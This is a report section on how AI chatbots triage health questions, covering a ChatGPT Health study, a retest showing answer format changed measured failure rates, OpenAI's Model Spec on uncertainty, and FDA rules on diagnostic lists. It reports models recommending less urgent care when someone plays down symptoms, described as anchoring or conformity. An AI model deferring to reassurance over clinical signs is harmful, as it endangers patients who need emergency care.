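ChatGPT Health recommended too low a level of care in 52% of emergencies. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it also recommended too much care in 65% of non-urgent cases. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting, an error that a better list of conditions would not have fixed.

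Playing down the symptoms had a large effect, with an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift towards less urgent care, according to Epocrates. If 10% of answers would have been less urgent anyway, that ratio would raise the share to about 57%. The researchers call this anchoring, but when the reassurance comes from another person, the effect may be closer to conformity. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect.

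OpenAI welcomed the research but objected that people are meant to use the tool over several messages, adding context as they go. Digital Health Insights reports that the researchers acknowledged this but said their scenarios gave the tool clear, standardised information. Both points have some merit, because real users often leave out details that the scenarios supplied, but the model can ask for them in a real conversation.

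*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* considers the study alongside the Oxford trial and concludes that patients should not yet use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. The 52% figure looks much less reliable after a later retest.

### How the answer format changed the result

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the data that Ramaswamy's team had released. They found that the 52% came from only four scenarios, the only ones for which D was the single accepted answer. Two were about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each scenario had 16 versions, giving 64 responses, and 33 of these rated the urgency too low. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 28 of the 32 asthma responses (88%) and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses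 (16%). Its good performance on strokes apparently did not count towards the 52% figure.

The researchers then gave the basic version of all 60 scenarios to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used either the original text or a version with the same facts rewritten in a patient's style, and asked for either a letter or a normal written reply. Two language models converted the written replies to letters.

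| Scenario text | Form of answer | Accepted level, all 60 scenarios | Too low, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Written reply | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Written reply | 78.7% | 50.0% |

With the patient-style text, asking the models for a written reply instead of a single letter raised the apparent failure rate in emergencies from 21% to 50%. But the judges had given a C to every written reply they marked too low. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check them. The judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions.

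This conditional advice resembles the third headache reply. By a rough keyword count, 60% of all the written replies made emergency care depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked a question. A physician who reviewed 23 difficult replies rated 20 safe, which is modest support for conditional advice. But a worried patient may remember "be seen today" and forget the circumstances in which they should go to hospital.

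Format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma scenario, three of five models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to choose a letter, and in 100% when they could write freely.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and their 60-scenario retest left out the versions in which someone played down the symptoms. In the released data, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in only one of the four basic emergency scenarios. Relatives do sometimes tell patients that a symptom is nothing, so the retest doesn't rule out a problem with the product. The researchers' earlier experiments did include such versions, for the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of each scenario, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7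 of the asthma versions and 9 of the ketoacidosis versions. Claude's answers varied particularly when someone played down the symptoms. The physician also disagreed that the asthma cases had to be emergencies, so part of the 52% may reflect disagreement among doctors.

The study's highest scores for choosing an action came when the researchers added an instruction to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently the patient needs care. Cancer, for example, can be very serious without needing an ambulance. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant chose an accepted level in 90.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 88.3%. The approach is promising, but each figure comes from a single run, so it needs a larger test.

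### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior." The Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it does not show how they actually behave.

Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly covered uncertainty. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, which included guidelines to express uncertainty and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Guidelines were the easiest kind of rule for developers and users to override. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) named expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm from a model's errors, along with giving users the information to make their own decisions.

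The Spec also included an example about dizziness. As phosseini summarises it, the model should mention possible causes, such as dehydration or low blood pressure, and encourage the user to see a professional, but not try to diagnose them. This avoids settling on one answer, but a list of harmless causes followed by a referral is closer to the hedged headache reply than to the ranked list.

A developer may have its own reasons to prefer an answer that just tells the user to see a doctor. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of its goals. Such an answer easily serves that goal, whether or not it helps the user decide how soon to go.

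OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed style guidance, because it wants more capable models to use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

These values can support different answers to the same health question. The user with the headache asked "What is it?", which sounds like a request for one diagnosis. But the user presumably wants to be safe and well, and faithfulness to that aim is a reason to ask about onset. Honesty is a reason to admit that the model can't tell. Harm minimisation is a reason to mention the haemorrhage, although the worry this causes is also a harm. The five values alone do not determine how many conditions to name or in what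 order.

OpenAI has been more specific about what it wants to improve. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports the company's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising urgent situations, explaining uncertainty and asking for relevant context. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, interviewing OpenAI's Karan Singhal in *Universal Medical Intelligence*, says the company trains models to acknowledge uncertainty while still offering their best guesses. This is close to the third headache reply, but it is harder than it sounds, since the related model GPT-5.5 often failed to notice that an exam question was unanswerable.

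### Lists and single outputs in US device regulation

US regulators have drawn a legal distinction between a list and a single answer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
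2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports clinicians or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The law does not mention lists. FDA introduced the distinction between several options and a single diagnosis in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), through its reading of the third criterion. Software that gave a clinician several options, ranked or not, could meet the criterion. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or a risk score for a particular disease could not. The agency considered software that gave a specific diagnosis to be directing the clinician's judgement.

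The FDA's reason was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. Citing a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference, it argued that people are more likely to accept a single output without considering other information. The later experiment on skin lesions suggests that a list offers limited protection, because misleading lists also made clinicians less accurate.

The law firm Sidley objected to the rule in its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022). It argued that Congress could not have meant automation bias to disqualify software, since all such software involves automation. It also warned that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when one outcome is by far the most likely.

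The FDA moved closer to this view in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. Software that gives a single specific output still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the agency also removed the sentence contrasting a single output with a list, and calls the changes "a bit confusing".

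| Output for a clinician | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, ranked or not | Can be outside device rules | Can be outside device rules |
| One specific diagnosis | Device | Device, but no enforcement if it is the only clinically appropriate option |
| Risk score for one disease | Device | Device, but no enforcement if a single score is clinically appropriate |
| Alarm for a stroke or another immediate danger | Device | Device |

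The first three rows assume that the software meets the other criteria. The guidance describes the FDA's current thinking and is not legally binding.

At a public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA official Aneesh Deoras described one of the agency's new examples, software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The software may present several diagnoses, or only one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable", and a clinician must review and finalise the result. Deoras said that software using a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if clinicians can properly review the basis for its recommendations.

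The example is sensible for a distinctive rash, but software that settles on a diagnosis too early will also treat the alternatives as highly improbable. Its own estimate is therefore a poor test of whether one diagnosis is enough. The phrase also refers only to probability. A 1% chance of haemorrhage may be highly improbable, but a doctor might still want to see it on the list.

Software for emergencies may still be regulated as a device even if it lists alternatives, because the FDA considers whether the clinician has time to review the basis for a recommendation. For example, software that warns a doctor of a probable brain haemorrhage would probably be a device even if it also listed migraine. In 2022 the FDA considered urgency under both the third and fourth criteria, but since 2026 it has considered it only under the fourth.

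### What applies to software for patients

None of these exclusions covers software that advises patients, including software that gives them a ranked list of possible conditions, because the third criterion requires the user to be a health professional. The FDA stated in its 2022 guidance that software advising patients meets the definition of a device. Deoras confirmed at the 2026 briefing that software intended to give patients recommendations fails the third criterion.

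However, a separate FDA policy does favour lists. It gives examples of lower-risk software for which the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements, even though the software may legally be a device. One example uses a checklist of common signs and symptoms to give "a list of possible medical conditions" and advice on when to consult a professional. Another uses a questionnaire to recommend a suitable type of health care facility.

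The third headache reply is closer to the first example than a confident diagnosis is, but a chatbot that answers any question in free conversation does much more than a checklist. The FDA's definition also depends on what the software is intended to do, and Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That statement might not settle whether the tool meets the definition if, in practice, it tells people what is probably wrong with them.

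The checklist example also does not specify which conditions the list must contain, so a list of only migraine and tension headache would fit its wording as well as one that included brain haemorrhage.
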